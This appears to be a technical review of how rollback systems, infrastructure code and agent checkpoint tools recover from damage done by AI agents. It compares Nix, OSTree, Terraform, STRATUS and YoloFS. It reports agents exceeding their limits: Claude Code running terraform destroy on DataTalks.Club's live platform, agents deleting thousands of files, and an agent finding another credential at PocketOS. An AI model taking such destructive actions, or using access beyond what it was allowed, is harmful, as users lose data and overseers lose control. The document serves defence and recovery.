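If the user has been working on the same machine in the meantime, a full rollback is probably the wrong choice. They can instead copy the report and the settings file back from a snapshot of the home directory, close any affected terminals and stop the web server by hand, but they have to know about all three changes. On ZFS, a comparison with the snapshot would list the two files but not the web server, because a running program is not a file on the disk.

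## How do transactional package managers and immutable system images roll back?

Transactional package managers and immutable system images store software separately from user data, so an operator can reverse a bad upgrade without losing recent documents, which a whole-disk rollback would discard. For the same reason, these systems can't recover a document that an agent has deleted.

### Why an ordinary upgrade is hard to reverse

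Most Linux systems install software through a package manager such as RPM. An RPM package contains a program's files, along with scripts that run when someone installs or removes it. A new version usually has the same file names as the old one, so RPM overwrites the old files. Dolstra (2006) calls this destructive upgrading in *The Purely Functional Software Deployment Model*, the thesis that describes the Nix package manager. Partway through the upgrade, the machine has some files from each version, and a program that starts then may crash or misbehave.

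To roll back an upgrade, someone has to find the old package and install it over the new one. This restores the old program files but may not undo what the new package's scripts did, such as creating a user account or converting a data file.

An upgrade can also break other programs, because many programs share libraries (files of ready-made code). Suppose a photo viewer and a scanner program both use version 1 of an image library, and a new photo viewer needs version 2. If version 2 is not fully compatible with version 1, upgrading the photo viewer breaks the scanner program. RPM can't keep both versions of the library if they use the same file names. The package managers apt and Portage also overwrite files in place, according to *NixOS*, a paper on a Linux system built with Nix.

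### Stores and generations in Nix and Guix

Nix never overwrites an installed package. It gives each package its own folder in a store, usually `/nix/store`. The folder's name begins with a hash, a string of characters that Nix computes from everything used to build the package, including the source code, the build script, the compiler and the libraries. A change to any of these produces a different hash and therefore a new folder.

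In Dolstra's example, Nix creates new folders for a new version of GTK, a library for drawing windows and buttons, and for the Firefox web browser, which depends on GTK. The basic C library doesn't depend on GTK, so it keeps its folder. The old Firefox still works because it still uses the old GTK. Nix also marks finished packages as read-only, so they don't change after installation.

Users don't have to type these long folder names to start a program. Nix creates a folder of links to the packages each user has chosen, and every installation, upgrade or removal creates a new folder of links, called a generation. Nix's *Profiles*, a page of the current manual, gives an example with Subversion, a version control program:

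1. Generation 42 links to Subversion 1.1.2, and a link named `default` points to generation 42.
2. The user installs Firefox and Subversion 1.1.3. Nix adds both to the store beside the old Subversion and creates generation 43, which links to the two new packages.
3. Nix redirects `default` to generation 43. This is a single step that either happens completely or not at all, so the user never has half an upgrade.
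4. If the new Subversion is faulty, the user runs `nix-env --rollback`. Nix points `default` back to generation 42, and the old version is available again.

Nix only redirects a link to roll back, so a rollback takes the same time no matter how much software has changed. Programs already running don't change until someone restarts them.

Old packages take up disk space until someone deletes the old generations and runs Nix's garbage collector, which removes every package that no remaining generation needs. An agent that frees disk space this way also prevents the user from rolling back to the deleted generations.

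Guix, another package manager, builds on Nix and uses the same kind of store and generations. Its website offers Dolstra's thesis as a description of Nix.

Nix manages packages, and NixOS extends its method to a complete Linux system, building the programs and settings from one written description. *Purely Functional System Configuration Management*, which introduced NixOS, notes that an operator can return to any earlier configuration that the garbage collector hasn't removed. A rollback doesn't change the description, which is outside the Nix store. If an agent put a bad setting in the description, someone has to correct it there too, or the next rebuild will bring it back.

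Dolstra divides a service, such as an online shop, into software, fixed configuration and mutable state. The mutable state is the data that changes as the service runs, such as the shop's orders. Nix can manage and roll back the software and configuration but not the mutable state.

### Immutable system images

An immutable image is a complete operating system that programs can't modify while it is running. An update prepares a second complete system, and the machine switches to it at the next restart.

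OSTree, which installs and updates immutable system images on Linux, calls each installed version a deployment and gives it an entry in the boot menu. Deployments share unchanged files through hard links, which are several names for the same data on disk, so a new version needs little more space than its new files (OSTree). Unlike copy-on-write, hard links don't protect the old version, because a program that changed a shared file in place would change it in every deployment that shares it. OSTree therefore makes the system folder `/usr` read-only.

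The tools rpm-ostree and bootc both build on OSTree. When a user adds RPM packages to an image with rpm-ostree, the tool assembles a new deployment that includes them. The newer tool, bootc, downloads the whole system as a container image, a format developers already use to distribute server software. To add a library, the operator builds a new image and restarts the machine into it. Red Hat does not support using rpm-ostree to change bootc systems that run RHEL, its version of Linux (Red Hat's *Using image mode for RHEL to build, deploy, and manage operating systems*).

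openSUSE's transactional updates use Btrfs snapshots instead. openSUSE's *High Level Concept* describes the steps. The update tool takes a snapshot of the running system, makes it writable, installs the new packages in it and sets it back to read-only. Finally, it makes this snapshot the default for the next restart. If the power fails before that last step, the machine starts the old system, which the update hasn't touched.

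This design can confuse an agent that is used to ordinary Linux. If the agent installs two packages with separate commands and doesn't restart in between, the second snapshot is built from the running system, which doesn't contain the first package, so only the second package is there after the restart. The agent can avoid this by adding `--continue` to the second command.

Many Android phones use a third design, with two sets of system partitions called slots A and B. The phone runs from one slot while an update writes the new version to the other. Both slots share one partition for apps, personal data and settings (Android Police, 2016).

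### One failed update, start by start

An agent might install a new kernel, the core of the operating system, that lacks the driver for the machine's disk. The machine then can't finish starting, so nobody can log in and type a rollback command. The boot loader, a small program that chooses which system to start, has to start the previous system automatically.

systemd's *Automatic Boot Assessment* describes how this works with a boot loader called systemd-boot. Each installed version has an entry file, and the name of a new version's file includes a counter. In this example, the administrator has allowed three attempts.

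| Start | Attempts left before | Attempts left after the boot loader updates the counter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 2 | The new kernel fails |
| Second | 2 | 1 | The new kernel fails |
| Third | 1 | 0 | The new kernel fails |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | The boot loader starts the previous version |

The boot loader lowers the counter before it starts the kernel, so even a sudden crash uses up an attempt. But if the machine freezes, someone has to restart it each time, unless it has a watchdog timer that does so automatically.

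When a start succeeds, systemd removes the counter from the file name and the new version becomes permanent. The operator can decide what counts as success. For example, a check can require that no background service has failed or, on desktop machines, wait until a minute after a user has logged in and opened a program.

Administrators can also write their own checks. Greenboot runs a set of scripts at every start, and the start counts as failed if any required script fails (Red Hat's *The greenboot health check*). *Transactional Updates with Btrfs and RPM* (Forster, 2017) describes health-checker, a similar tool for SUSE and openSUSE that rolls back automatically when a check fails. For example, a script could test whether the scanner program still opens, and so catch the library conflict as well as a broken kernel.

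An Android phone with two slots updates in a similar sequence. If it is running from slot A, it first marks slot B as unbootable, so that a restart during the update leads back to A. It then writes the new version to B, verifies the copy, makes B the active slot and restarts. If B runs out of start attempts before it is marked as having started successfully, the boot loader marks it as unbootable and returns to A (Android Open Source Project).

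A system can start successfully and still have faults. The Android Open Source Project's *A/B (seamless) system updates* explains that a phone about to install an update marks its current slot as successful even if the user interface keeps crashing, because the update may fix the crashes.

Automatic recovery can fail too. jreder's *MicroOS upgrade failed and screwed up nodes by deleting the root filesystem* describes a November 2023 failure in clusters of servers running MicroOS, an openSUSE system with transactional updates. The servers had updated themselves without trouble for about six months before an automatic upgrade failed on all of them. After the restart, the folder that should have held the snapshots was empty, which made health-checker fail too. According to a follow-up on openSUSE's mailing list, the administrators rescued most of the affected machines by going back to a working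 snapshot.

Automatic updates can undo a manual rollback. On RHEL, they are on by default and will reinstall the faulty image and restart the machine within one to three hours of a rollback (Red Hat's *Managing RHEL bootc images*), so the operator has to switch them off first.

### What a rollback leaves alone

| System | Programs | System settings | Databases and logs | Home directories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
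| Nix on another Linux system | Earlier generation | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| NixOS | Earlier generation | Restored if they come from the system's description | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| OSTree and bootc | Earlier deployment | That deployment's own copy | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| openSUSE transactional updates | Earlier snapshot | That snapshot's own copy | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Android with two slots | Earlier system version; the user's apps stay unchanged | User's settings unchanged | App data unchanged | Personal data unchanged |

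Linux systems usually keep databases and logs in the folder `/var`. All OSTree deployments of one operating system share a single `/var`, and OSTree's *Deployments* specifies that OSTree never touches its contents. If an online shop installs an update at 9:00 and rolls it back at 11:00, it keeps the orders from those two hours. bootc's *Filesystem* likewise explains that `/var` is separate because rolling back the PostgreSQL database program shouldn't affect the database itself.

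A rollback doesn't always remove software installed by hand. openSUSE's default layout excludes `/usr/local` and `/opt`, where such software usually goes, from snapshots so that a rollback doesn't uninstall it (openSUSE). A faulty program that an agent put there would therefore remain after the rollback. On a RHEL system managed by bootc, both folders are part of the image and read-only by default, so an agent couldn't install the program there while the system was running.

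System settings, which are mostly in `/etc`, are more complicated because both the image and the user change them. When OSTree creates a new deployment, it starts with the new image's default settings and carries over any files on the machine that differ from the old image's defaults. If the new image also changed one of those files, OSTree keeps the local version (Red Hat (2025)). An agent's bad setting therefore survives upgrades.

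`bootc rollback` returns the machine to the old deployment with the settings it had when the machine last ran it. It doesn't merge in later changes to `/etc`, so the good ones are lost along with the bad. The main text of Red Hat's chapter and bootc's manual page both contradict a note in the chapter that suggests a rollback preserves current settings. To keep a good setting, the user can copy the file to `/var` before rolling back. The user can also run `bootc switch` to install the old image as a new deployment and merge in the current settings, but this carries over the agent's bad settings too.

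Settings can also disappear during an update. On openSUSE, a user or agent may edit a settings file while a new snapshot is waiting for a restart. If the update changed the same file, the machine loses the local edit when it starts the new snapshot and records the conflict in the system log (openSUSE). SUSE's *Recommended update for transactional-update* (2024) fixed a related bug that could reset changes to `/etc` when several snapshots accumulated without a restart. OSTree can avoid the problem by waiting until the machine shuts down to merge local settings into the new version.

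Some systems discard local settings on purpose. AutoSD, a Linux system for cars, has a temporary `/etc` (CentOS), so a restart undoes any change an agent makes to settings there. The drawback is that administrators have to put every lasting setting into the image.

### Old programs and converted data

Keeping data out of a rollback causes trouble when a new version of a program has changed the data's format. Suppose version 1 of a booking program stores each customer's full name in one column of its database. Version 2 splits this into a first name and a last name, and converts the whole database when it first starts. If the operator then finds a fault and rolls the system back, the rollback restores version 1 as designed, but the program can't run because the full-name column no longer exists.

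OSTree leaves each program to convert its own data to a new format. openSUSE makes `/var` inaccessible to the update because the old program is still running and needs its data in the old format, so the conversion has to wait until the new system starts.

Some systems try to find faults before the conversion. Android checks the new system's integrity before it starts services that could make irreversible changes. Red Hat advises greenboot users not to start third-party programs until an update has passed the checks. Neither precaution helps if the fault appears a day later, as in the booking example.

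The operator can prepare for that by taking a separate snapshot of the database just before version 2 first starts. Restoring it along with the old program gives a working system, but loses the bookings made since. The program's developers can avoid this loss by having version 2 and the next few releases keep the old column up to date, so that either version can read the data. Even then, the old version may have security holes that version 2 fixed.

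### A library, a time zone and a folder of photographs

Suppose a user asks an agent to make the photo viewer work with a new camera and to tidy up the pictures. The agent installs version 2 of the image library, which breaks the scanner program. Because the pictures have the wrong times, it changes the machine's time zone, a setting in `/etc`, to one that is also wrong. It then deletes a folder of photographs from the user's home directory because it takes them for duplicates. The user rolls back to the previous version of the system.

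| The agent's error | Ordinary package manager | Nix on another Linux system | NixOS | bootc or openSUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting library | Stays until someone reinstalls version 1 | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Time zone, changed before the restart into the new version | Stays wrong | Stays wrong | Corrected if the agent changed the system's description | Stays wrong |
| Time zone, changed after that restart | Stays wrong | Stays wrong | Corrected if the agent changed the system's description | Corrected |
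| Deleted photographs | Stay deleted | Stay deleted | Stay deleted | Stay deleted |

With Nix, the library probably wouldn't have caused a conflict, because a scanner installed through Nix would have kept using version 1. With bootc or openSUSE, the agent can't add the library to the running system. It has to prepare a new version of the system and restart the machine, and this restart determines what happens to the time zone.

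If the agent changes the time zone before the restart into an updated system, it changes the old system's copy of `/etc`, and the update carries the change into the new one. Both copies are wrong, so rolling back doesn't undo the change. If the agent makes the change after the restart, the old copy still has the right time zone and the rollback restores it. An operator who relies on these rollbacks should save a copy of `/etc` before the agent starts work.

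The photographs are gone in every case. To recover them, the user needs a separate snapshot or backup of the home directory.

Most of the evidence for these systems comes from software updates, not from work with agents, but the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected give a rough idea of how much the systems could help. Only 15% of cases involved harm to system files, so a system rollback alone would have helped in at most about that share. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the damaged files may have been settings or data that a rollback doesn't restore.

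The user whose agent removed a whole set of compiling tools could have restored them by rolling back if the tools had been part of an earlier Nix generation or OSTree deployment. If the tools had been in a read-only `/usr`, an ordinary delete command would have failed.

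## Can infrastructure code rebuild what an agent destroys?

An agent with access to a company's cloud account can delete servers, networks and databases, and a system image of one machine can't bring those back. If the company manages its cloud with infrastructure as code, it can rebuild the servers and networks quickly. It can also recreate the databases, but they will be empty unless someone has kept a copy of the data.

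### Text, state record and plan

Infrastructure as code means describing servers, networks and databases in text files, which a tool uses to create them. Terraform, made by HashiCorp, is one such tool, and OpenTofu is an open-source alternative that works in nearly the same way. Both call each object described in the files a resource.

The tool also keeps a state record, which links every resource in the text to a real object in the cloud. HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* explains that early prototypes used labels on the cloud objects instead, but many objects can't carry labels.

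Before it changes anything, the tool makes a plan. According to OpenTofu's *Command*, it checks the real objects to bring the state record up to date, compares the text with the record, and lists the changes that would make the objects match the text. Applying the plan carries out those changes. HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference* gives the rules:

- If a resource is in the text but not in the state record, Terraform creates it.
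- If it is in the record but not in the text, Terraform destroys it.
- If its settings differ from the text, Terraform changes them. Where the cloud service doesn't allow that, Terraform destroys the object and creates a new one.

Suppose a car rental firm's booking site has three resources: a network, a web server and a database. The events in the first three rows of this table happen in order, and each of the other rows starts from a working site with 5,000 bookings.

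| Event | Resources in the text | Resources in the state record | Plan | Result of applying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm sets up the site | All three | None | 3 to add | A working site, which then takes 5,000 bookings |
| An agent removes the database from the text | Network, server | All three | 1 to destroy | The database and its bookings are gone |
| The firm reverts the text | All three | Network, server | 1 to add | A new, empty database |
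| Someone loses the state record | All three | None | 3 to add | A second site with an empty database |
| Someone swaps in another project's record | All three | The other project's resources | 3 to add, all of the other project's to destroy | A second site, and the other project is gone |
| Someone enlarges the server by hand | All three, with the old server size | All three | 1 to change | The server has its old size again |

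### Why reverting the text is not an undo

Reverting the infrastructure code restores the database's name, size and settings, but not the bookings, which were never in the code. The result is the same if the agent deletes the database with the cloud provider's own commands and leaves the code unchanged. The next plan lists the missing database as one to add, and applying it creates an empty database.

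In the HashiCorp forum thread *Apply previous state file or undo plan*, thenom asked how to use an old state file to undo an apply. Someone replied that rolling back isn't a well-defined operation for most of the objects Terraform manages. If an apply has replaced one object with another, the closest thing to an undo is to destroy the replacement and create a third object.

HashiCorp's *Terraform Rollback and Infrastructure Recovery Best Practices* recommends reverting the code in Git, reviewing the new plan and then applying it. It warns that restoring an old state record without the matching code may cause unintended changes. If an apply fails halfway, Terraform doesn't undo the changes it has already made. It records them and stops, and the user has to fix the error and apply again (HashiCorp's *Apply Terraform configuration*).

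By default the state record is a file in the folder where someone runs Terraform, so it is easy to lose or overwrite. HashiCorp recommends keeping it in shared remote storage, with a lock that stops two people from changing it at once. Terraform has also damaged records itself, through a bug in versions 1.1.0 and 1.1.1 that could empty the file while the tool reported success (HashiCorp's *Terraform applied no changes and unexpectedly emptied the State File*).

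If an agent weakens a server's settings directly, applying the infrastructure code again restores them, provided the code is still correct. But this also removes an engineer's emergency fix unless someone has added it to the code. GitLab compares its code with its real infrastructure every day, and its *Terraform Broken Main* tells engineers to overwrite a change made outside the code only if it is temporary and safe to lose.

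### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

On 26 February 2026, Claude Code deleted the live course platform of DataTalks.Club, a community that runs free courses on data and machine learning. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, described the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published under the name alexeyondata, and added details in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

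Grigorev was adding a second website to the Terraform project that already ran the course platform. Claude Code advised him to keep the two apart, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month by sharing a network. He had recently changed computers, and Terraform's state file was still on the old one, so Terraform planned to create about a hundred resources instead of the five or six he expected. He had turned off permission prompts, so the agent was already applying the plan by the time he stopped it.

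Some duplicates now existed, and Grigorev told the agent to delete only those. While it worked, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer as an archive and pointed the agent to it. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the current state record with the old one, and he didn't notice. The agent then proposed finishing the job with `terraform destroy`, and he let it.

That command destroys everything in the state record (HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure*), and the record now listed the live platform. At about 11 p.m. Grigorev lost the network, the servers, the load balancers (which spread visitors across servers) and the database, which held two and a half years of homework and projects. The automated backups on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, were deleted too.

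Grigorev upgraded his AWS support plan, which added about 10% to his bill, and a support engineer found a snapshot that wasn't visible in his account. While he waited, he fairly quickly rebuilt other parts of the platform with Terraform and created an empty database. AWS restored the snapshot 24 hours after the deletion, and he used Terraform to create a database from it, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

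He doesn't mention any permanent loss. But AWS took its nightly snapshot at 2 a.m., so if it restored that one, up to 21 hours of students' work would have been missing.

Fortune (2026) gave the root cause as a small setup mistake on the new laptop, but that mistake only produced duplicates. The platform survived until the agent swapped the state record and ran the destroy command.

### Guards against deletion

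Terraform normally shows a plan listing what it will destroy and asks for confirmation. The list would have included Grigorev's live database, so reading it would probably have prevented the loss. A plan can go out of date if someone changes the cloud between review and apply, so OpenTofu advises users to check the final plan again. Alternatively, the reviewer can save the approved plan to a file and have the tool carry out exactly those changes. The file may contain readable passwords, so it needs protection.

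Terraform rejects any plan that would destroy a resource whose code includes the rule `prevent_destroy`. But removing the resource from the code also removes the rule, so the agent in the booking example would have removed the database's protection along with its description. OpenTofu version 1.12 lets the rule depend on a variable, so the same code can protect a live database and leave a test one unprotected. However, an agent could then turn off the protection by changing one value.

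AWS has its own deletion protection, which blocks the request whichever tool sends it. According to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*, it is on by default for databases created through the website, so anyone who creates one through Terraform should set it explicitly. AWS's protection would have stopped the command in Grigorev's case, and he has since turned on both kinds. Neither is a strong barrier to an agent with full access, because a single command turns off the AWS setting without interrupting the database.

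**Retained snapshots.** AWS treats three kinds of copy differently when someone deletes a database:

| Copy | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Automated backups | AWS deletes those in the same region unless the request asks to keep them; any it keeps expire on their usual schedule |
| Final snapshot | AWS takes one if the request asks for it, and keeps it |
| Snapshots taken by hand | AWS keeps them |

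Terraform's `skip_final_snapshot` setting controls whether AWS takes a final snapshot before deleting a database. Fluid Attacks' *Lack of protection against deletion* lists a database with this set to "true" as an example of unsafe code. AWS can take a final snapshot only while the database is available, so if an agent has already broken it, an earlier snapshot may be the only way to restore it.

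AWS's documentation is inconsistent about whether a database can be recovered without any of these copies. *DeleteDBInstance* states that deleted automated backups can't be recovered, while the page on deleting databases tells users to contact support immediately because recovery may be possible for up to six days. Grigorev's recovery fits the second description, but AWS doesn't promise that recovery will work. He now exports a copy every night to storage independent of the database and its state record.

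With separate credentials for planning and applying changes, an agent could edit infrastructure code and see the resulting plan, but a person would have to approve the apply. HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted service, can use a different AWS role for each step (HashiCorp's *Use dynamic credentials with the AWS provider*). HashiCorp's *AWS quick setup* suggests read-only permissions for planning. This separation fails if a code change triggers an apply automatically, or if the agent finds another credential, as an agent did at PocketOS.

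Grigorev no longer lets agents run any Terraform commands. He kept everything in one AWS account because separate accounts would be too much work for one person. He acknowledges that a larger team should use separate accounts, so that an agent working on a test system can't reach the live one.

### STRATUS: undoing repairs that make things worse

These guards mostly stop an agent from acting. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) instead lets agents try repairs on a faulty cloud service and undo the ones that make matters worse. It works on Kubernetes, which runs programs across many servers. Like Terraform, Kubernetes works from a description of what should exist.

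STRATUS has separate agents to detect a fault, diagnose it, repair it and undo failed repairs. Only the last two can change anything, and they never do so at the same time. The system scores how bad a state *s* is with a severity formula:

μ(s) = w₁|A| + w₂|V| + w₃|L|

Here |A| is the number of alerts, |V| the number of broken service guarantees and |L| the number of unhealthy servers. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive, and a complete outage has infinite severity.

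The repair agent records the current state and then runs up to 20 commands. STRATUS keeps the repair if severity ends no higher than it began, and otherwise undoes all of it. In one of the paper's examples, severity starts at 12, rises to 18 while a server is out of use and ends at 9, so STRATUS keeps the repair. In another, the repair installs a faulty program version and severity rises from 15 to 30, so STRATUS returns the service to 15. Chen and colleagues use this rule to prove that severity between repairs never exceeds its starting level.

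The formula doesn't count lost data. If a repair deleted last year's bookings without setting off an alert, the rule would keep it.

The proof also assumes that an undo restores the earlier state exactly. To approximate this, STRATUS rejects any action that has no undo, and replaces some destructive actions with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. For other changes, it saves the old description of each affected object and restores those descriptions in reverse order. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may not cover an application's own data or its effects on other systems, and some actions have no inverse.

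They tested STRATUS on emulated cloud services with injected faults, using 13 repair problems from a benchmark called AIOpsLab and 18 from another called ITBench. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, it solved 9 of the 13 AIOpsLab problems, compared with 6 for the best rival agent using the same model. On ITBench it solved half, compared with 9.2% for the benchmark's own agent. The researchers then removed parts of the system to see which mattered:

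| Version of STRATUS | AIOpsLab problems solved | ITBench problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 9 of 13 | 9 of 18 |
| Retries without undoing the failed repair | 3 of 13 | 9 of 18 |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 2 of 18 |

On AIOpsLab, retrying helped little unless STRATUS first undid the failed repair. On ITBench, the undo made no difference, mainly because restarting the affected programs cleared the fault in eight problems. Real faults such as a wrong setting often survive a restart, so AIOpsLab is probably the better test of undo, although its 13 problems are a small sample. The extra attempts also took time, with STRATUS averaging about 13.5 minutes per AIOpsLab problem, compared with under 4 for the best rival.

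GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current agents probably need fewer attempts. However, *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of reliability research, notes that the evidence for practices such as rolling back agents' actions still comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

A newer benchmark suggests that a health check straight after a repair misses a lot. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of agent program and model on 12 infrastructure tasks, such as recovering a crashed service. The agents passed 91.5% of checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% of checks on whether the result would last, for example through a restart, and 38.9% of checks on whether they had cleaned up after themselves. These figures come from different sets of checks, so they don't follow the same repairs over time. But a rule like STRATUS's, which compares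 severity just before and just after a repair, could keep a repair that disappears at the next restart.

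## How well do the undo systems built for agents work?

STRATUS lets agents undo failed repairs to a cloud service, and other systems let them undo changes to the files or desktop of a single machine. The developers of these systems hope that undo will both limit the harm an agent does and help it finish its task. A system can provide one benefit without the other, since an agent may restore every file it damaged and still fail at its task, or finish the task and leave damage that nobody checked for.

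### Checkpoints in current products

The table compares the return points in eight products, according to their makers' current documentation. A turn is one user request and the agent's work on it.

| Product | What it saves | When | What it leaves out | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Messages, results and pending steps | After each step of the workflow | Files, running programs | Off until a developer adds it |
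| Claude Code | Files changed with its own editing tools; the conversation | At each user prompt | Files changed by commands | On |
| Cline | All project files; the task's messages | After each file edit or command | Files outside the project | On |
| Hermes | Project files | Before a file edit or a listed destructive command, at most once per folder per turn | Files over 10 MB, very large projects, files in containers | Off |
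| Docker Agent | Files in a Git project | At the start and end of each turn | Files that Git ignores, new files over 2 MiB, the conversation | Off |
| Gemini CLI | Project files; the conversation; the pending tool call | Before a tool call | Files outside the project | Off |
| Replit | Project files, installed packages, the conversation, the development database | At milestones in the agent's work | The live database | On |
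| E2B | The whole sandbox, including memory | When the developer's program requests it | Everything outside the sandbox | On request |

LangGraph, made by LangChain, has three settings for how reliably it saves its progress. LangChain's *Checkpointers* says the fastest setting writes nothing until the run ends, so a crash halfway through loses every step. Even at the most reliable setting, the next step can begin before the last save has finished, and a crash can lose the latest checkpoints. LangChain's *Use time travel* warns that when a user returns to an earlier checkpoint, LangGraph runs every later step again, including requests to outside services.

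Claude Code keeps copies of files for the last 100 checkpoints in a session, and normally deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. Anthropic says that restoring a checkpoint doesn't undo changes made by commands, skips files that are links, and usually doesn't undo edits by subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts). The agent that deleted 48,218 project files in September 2026 used a script, so Claude Code's checkpoints could have restored few, if any, of them.

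Cline, Hermes, Docker Agent and Gemini CLI keep their copies in a hidden Git repository, separate from the project's own. Unlike Cline, Hermes can miss a destructive command. The list of such commands in *Checkpoints and /rollback*, by Hermes's maker Nous Research, doesn't cover a Python script that deletes files, for example. An earlier checkpoint from the same turn may still help, for instance if the agent first wrote the script with Hermes's own file tool. But Hermes also skips any folder with more than 50,000 files, so it might well have skipped the project that lost 48,218 files.

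By default, a Hermes rollback keeps the user's own edits. Hermes records a hash of each file it writes with its file tools, and restores a file only if the current contents still match that hash. If it has no such records for the project, it restores everything. The hash check also seems to leave some of the agent's own damage in place. If the agent changes a file with a terminal command, the contents no longer match the hash, and Hermes would treat the change as the user's. The user can force a full restore, but this also overwrites their real edits. Hermes takes a snapshot before each rollback, so the user can reverse a bad rollback.

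Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, saves the tool call it was about to make. After a restore, it proposes the call again, and the user can run, change or ignore it, according to Gemini CLI's *Checkpointing*. By contrast, the `/undo` command in Docker's agent changes only the files and leaves the conversation as it is.

Replit's checkpoints include the contents of a database, but a rollback restores them only if the user selects an extra option. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, this option covers only the development database. To recover a live database, such as the one Jason Lemkin lost in July 2025, the user has to run a separate point-in-time restore, which returns the database to its state at a chosen moment.

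E2B has the widest recovery boundary of the eight, but the developer has to decide when to take a snapshot. Restoring one starts a new sandbox and leaves the old one running. E2B's *Sandbox snapshots* warns that taking a snapshot briefly pauses the sandbox and drops its open connections, so a program controlling it has to reconnect. E2B's *Filesystem only snapshots* describes an option to save the files without the memory.

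Cline's makers write that checkpoints eliminate nearly all the consequences of a mistake, and recommend them to users who turn on automatic approval. At best, this is true of mistakes inside the project, and much of the harm that Zhong and colleagues documented extended outside it.

### How YoloFS holds changes back

YoloFS, the filesystem that Zhong and colleagues designed, covers every file the agent can reach, inside the project or not. It runs on Linux and works with Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot. It mainly works by staging the agent's changes in a separate place and leaving the real files unchanged until the user accepts the changes.

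The agent sees the machine's usual folders, but YoloFS maps each path to a real file, a staged copy or nothing. Suppose a folder contains three files, and the agent edits one, deletes another and renames the third.

| Agent's action | What YoloFS does | What the agent sees | What is in the real folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits `notes.txt` | Copies the file to its own store and edits the copy | The new text | The old text |
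| Deletes `old.txt` | Marks the path as empty | No such file | `old.txt` |
| Renames `plan.txt` to `final.txt` | Points the new path to the real file and marks the old path as empty | `final.txt` | `plan.txt` |

When the agent finishes, the user sees a list of every file it added, changed, deleted or renamed. The user can commit the changes to the real files, abort to discard them, or leave them staged and decide later. The agent can't commit or abort, because YoloFS rejects those requests when they come from the agent's side.

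OverlayFS can hold changes back too, but its upper tree contains only their combined result, so undoing one bad command would require discarding the whole session. YoloFS also records every change in a journal and, after each command, adds a marker that serves as a snapshot. It then shows the agent which files the command changed. The agent can return to any earlier marker, an operation Zhong and colleagues call travel.

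Travelling back doesn't erase anything. In this example, an agent changes its mind twice:

| Event | Commands whose changes are in effect |
|---|---|
| Command A adds a report | A |
| Command B replaces the test files | A, B |
| The agent decides B was a mistake and travels to the marker after A | A |
| Command C adds different test files | A, C |
| The agent decides B was right after all and travels to the marker after B | A, B |

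YoloFS rebuilds a state by replaying the parts of the journal that led to it and skipping the abandoned parts. Command C's changes, which a ZFS rollback would have erased, stay in the journal and the store, so the user can still inspect them and the agent could return to them.

Restoring an earlier state can't undo a data leak, so YoloFS checks reads before they happen. The user can set a rule for any file or folder: allow all access, allow only reading, ask before changes, ask before any access, or refuse all access. A folder's rule applies to everything inside it unless a more specific rule exists.

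By default, YoloFS asks the user before a program opens files in their home directory. For example, if an agent installs a charting program and a script hidden in the package tries to read the user's SSH key, which can be used to log in to other machines, YoloFS pauses the script and asks the user whether to allow access to that file. A prompt to approve the installation command would not have mentioned the key. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS refuses access. The user can also make the answer permanent, so that it applies to any command that tries to read that file.

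### Eleven commands with hidden damage

To test whether YoloFS limits harm, Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command does hidden damage. In one, a formatting tool deletes the documentation, and in another, a packaging step deletes the source code. Some of the commands were short scripts that the agent could read, while others ran through several layers of scripts or were compiled programs. Nobody told the agents to look for damage. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, did the tasks with and without YoloFS, and three other agents did them without it.

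| Agent | Agent reversed the damage | Damage held back for the user to reject | Agent asked the user first | Damage to real files | Command never ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Codex | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Copilot | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 2 |

Codex asked its 11 questions after its sandbox had blocked a command, and each one requested permission to run that command outside the sandbox. The prompt showed the command but not what it would destroy, so a user could easily have agreed.

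With YoloFS, Claude usually realised from the list of changes that something was wrong. After running a linter, a tool that checks code for errors, it saw that two files were missing, judged this unusual for a linter and rolled back. In the three tasks where Claude accepted the changes, the damage looked like part of the job. A deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, an installer overwrote the project's settings, and a repair tool reset two settings files.

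YoloFS still kept those changes away from the real files, but nobody reviewed them in the test. Users who approve almost every prompt might approve a list of changed files just as readily, though the list at least shows the deletion, which a command often doesn't.

The projects were also tiny, with between 10 and 41 lines of code each. Zhong and colleagues kept them small to make unexpected changes easier for the agents to detect. A real build may change hundreds of files, and an agent would probably overlook more of the damage. YoloFS would still hold the changes back, but the user would have a much longer list to check.

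It is also unclear how much the undo itself contributed to the eight corrections. YoloFS gave Claude a list of changed files and a way to undo the changes, and plain Claude Code had neither. With only the list, Claude might have noticed the damage just as often, but by then the real files would have been gone.

Zhong and colleagues used a different set of 112 tasks to test whether YoloFS interferes with routine work. Each task was a single operation, such as copying or deleting a file. Claude Code completed 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it, and the number of times it needed the user fell from 0.9 per task to 0.4. Most of the reduction came from work inside the project, where Claude Code needed the user 0.8 times per task without YoloFS and never with it. For files elsewhere the difference was small, at 1.1 without YoloFS and 0.9 with it.

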